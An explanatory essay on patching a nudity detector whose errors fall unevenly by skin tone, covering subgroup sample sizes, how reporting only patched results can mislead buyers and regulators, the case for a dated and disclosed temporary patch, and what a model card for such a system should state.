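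Gaps like this occur in practice. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a general-purpose model on five collections of chest X-rays and found that it missed disease too often in women, younger patients, Black patients and combined groups such as Black women.

The test needs enough images in each subgroup of the finer breakdown. With 200 images of older women in each skin tone group, the 95% interval for the 20-point gap runs from about 12 to 28 points. With 20 in each, it would run from roughly −4 to 44, and the operator could truthfully report no significant difference. A report should list the groups that were too small to judge, instead of leaving them out or averaging them in with other groups.

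### How a patch can mislead buyers and regulators

A vendor that publishes only the 5-point figure is telling the truth, but a buyer may conclude that the detector itself now works almost equally well for everyone and use it somewhere the patch doesn't run. Without separate figures for the base detector, the buyer also can't work out what happens when the gate fails. François and colleagues note that engineers who evaluate child safety tools typically can't even find out which general approach a vendor uses, so they are unlikely to discover a patch.

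A regulator that relies on a single test before release can make the same mistake. Yang and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration doesn't require outside validation of medical AI and relies on the maker's own assessment. Their results suggest that this assessment may not hold at another hospital. A vendor's assurance about a patched nudity detector has the same weakness, and the vendor may also have trained the patch on errors very similar to those in the test.

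The patch can also reduce the pressure to collect better data. Representative nude images are expensive to obtain with consent, and a 5-point gap makes the work look nearly finished. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that published performance figures show developers what to improve and funders where research is most needed. If only the patched result is public, neither group sees the 25-point gap. No one seems to have measured whether patches delay better data collection, but the argument from incentives is plausible. Microsoft, IBM and Megvii released better gender classifiers after *Gender Shades* published their error rates for darker-skinned women.

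The same problem arises in engineering. Sculley and colleagues at Google warn that correcting one model with another can lead to an "improvement deadlock", in which making either model more accurate makes the whole system worse. In the log-odds example, an engineer who fixed the base detector would see false alarms go up and might abandon the fix. Sculley and colleagues recommend building the correction into the original model, or using a separate model for the second task, even though that takes more resources.

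### The reply: disclose the patch and date it

None of this justifies leaving people unprotected while a better detector is built. If the system receives 2,000 nude images of darker-skinned people a month, the patch finds 400 more of them each month. Over nine months of retraining, that comes to 3,600 images that the base detector would have missed. Some may be intimate pictures of people who never agreed to their publication. Withholding the patch to keep up pressure on the vendor would harm those people.

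This reply works if the patch is openly temporary. The operator has to publish the base detector's error rates beside the patched ones, so that the original gap stays visible, and set a date by which it will either retire the patch or explain publicly why it is still there. Because a date is easy to extend, the operator should also say in advance what result would end the patch's use, such as a new base detector that does at least as well on its own as the patched system in every group tested.

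An operator that buys the detector from another company can't promise to retrain it, but can report the errors to the vendor, set a date for testing alternatives, and renew the contract only if the vendor makes progress. If nobody is working on the base detector, the operator should call the patch permanent and budget for testing it after every update.

### What a model card should state

OpenAI's model card for its child abuse classifier has sections on demographic performance and known limitations, and a card for a patched nudity detector could put most of the necessary information under the same headings. Its error rates could follow the layout of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card, which gives separate figures for each filter, for what the second filter adds, and for both together. With the base detector and the patch in place of the two filters, this layout would show how much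 the system depends on the patch.

The card should state:

- that the system has a patch, which fault it is meant to correct and what the developer thinks caused the fault;
- the versions and dates of the base detector, gate and patch, and which products run without the patch;
- what the gate measures, how often it opens for each group and what share of the base detector's misses it lets through;
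- recall and false positive rates for the base alone, the patch alone and the whole system, with the patch's added detections and false alarms, and the cost in precision at a realistic share of nude images;
- those rates for each skin tone group and for combinations with gender, age and lighting, with the number of images and an interval for each, and a list of the groups too small to judge;
- separate results for photographs and generated images, and the conditions nobody has tested;
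- which tests the developer repeats when the base detector changes, and when it last ran them;
- the plan for retraining, the date of the next review and the result that will retire the patch.

The developer can leave out the gate's exact cut-off, since someone could use it to edit a picture to keep the gate shut. This risk is a weaker reason to withhold the error rates, because platforms need them to decide which pictures human reviewers should see.
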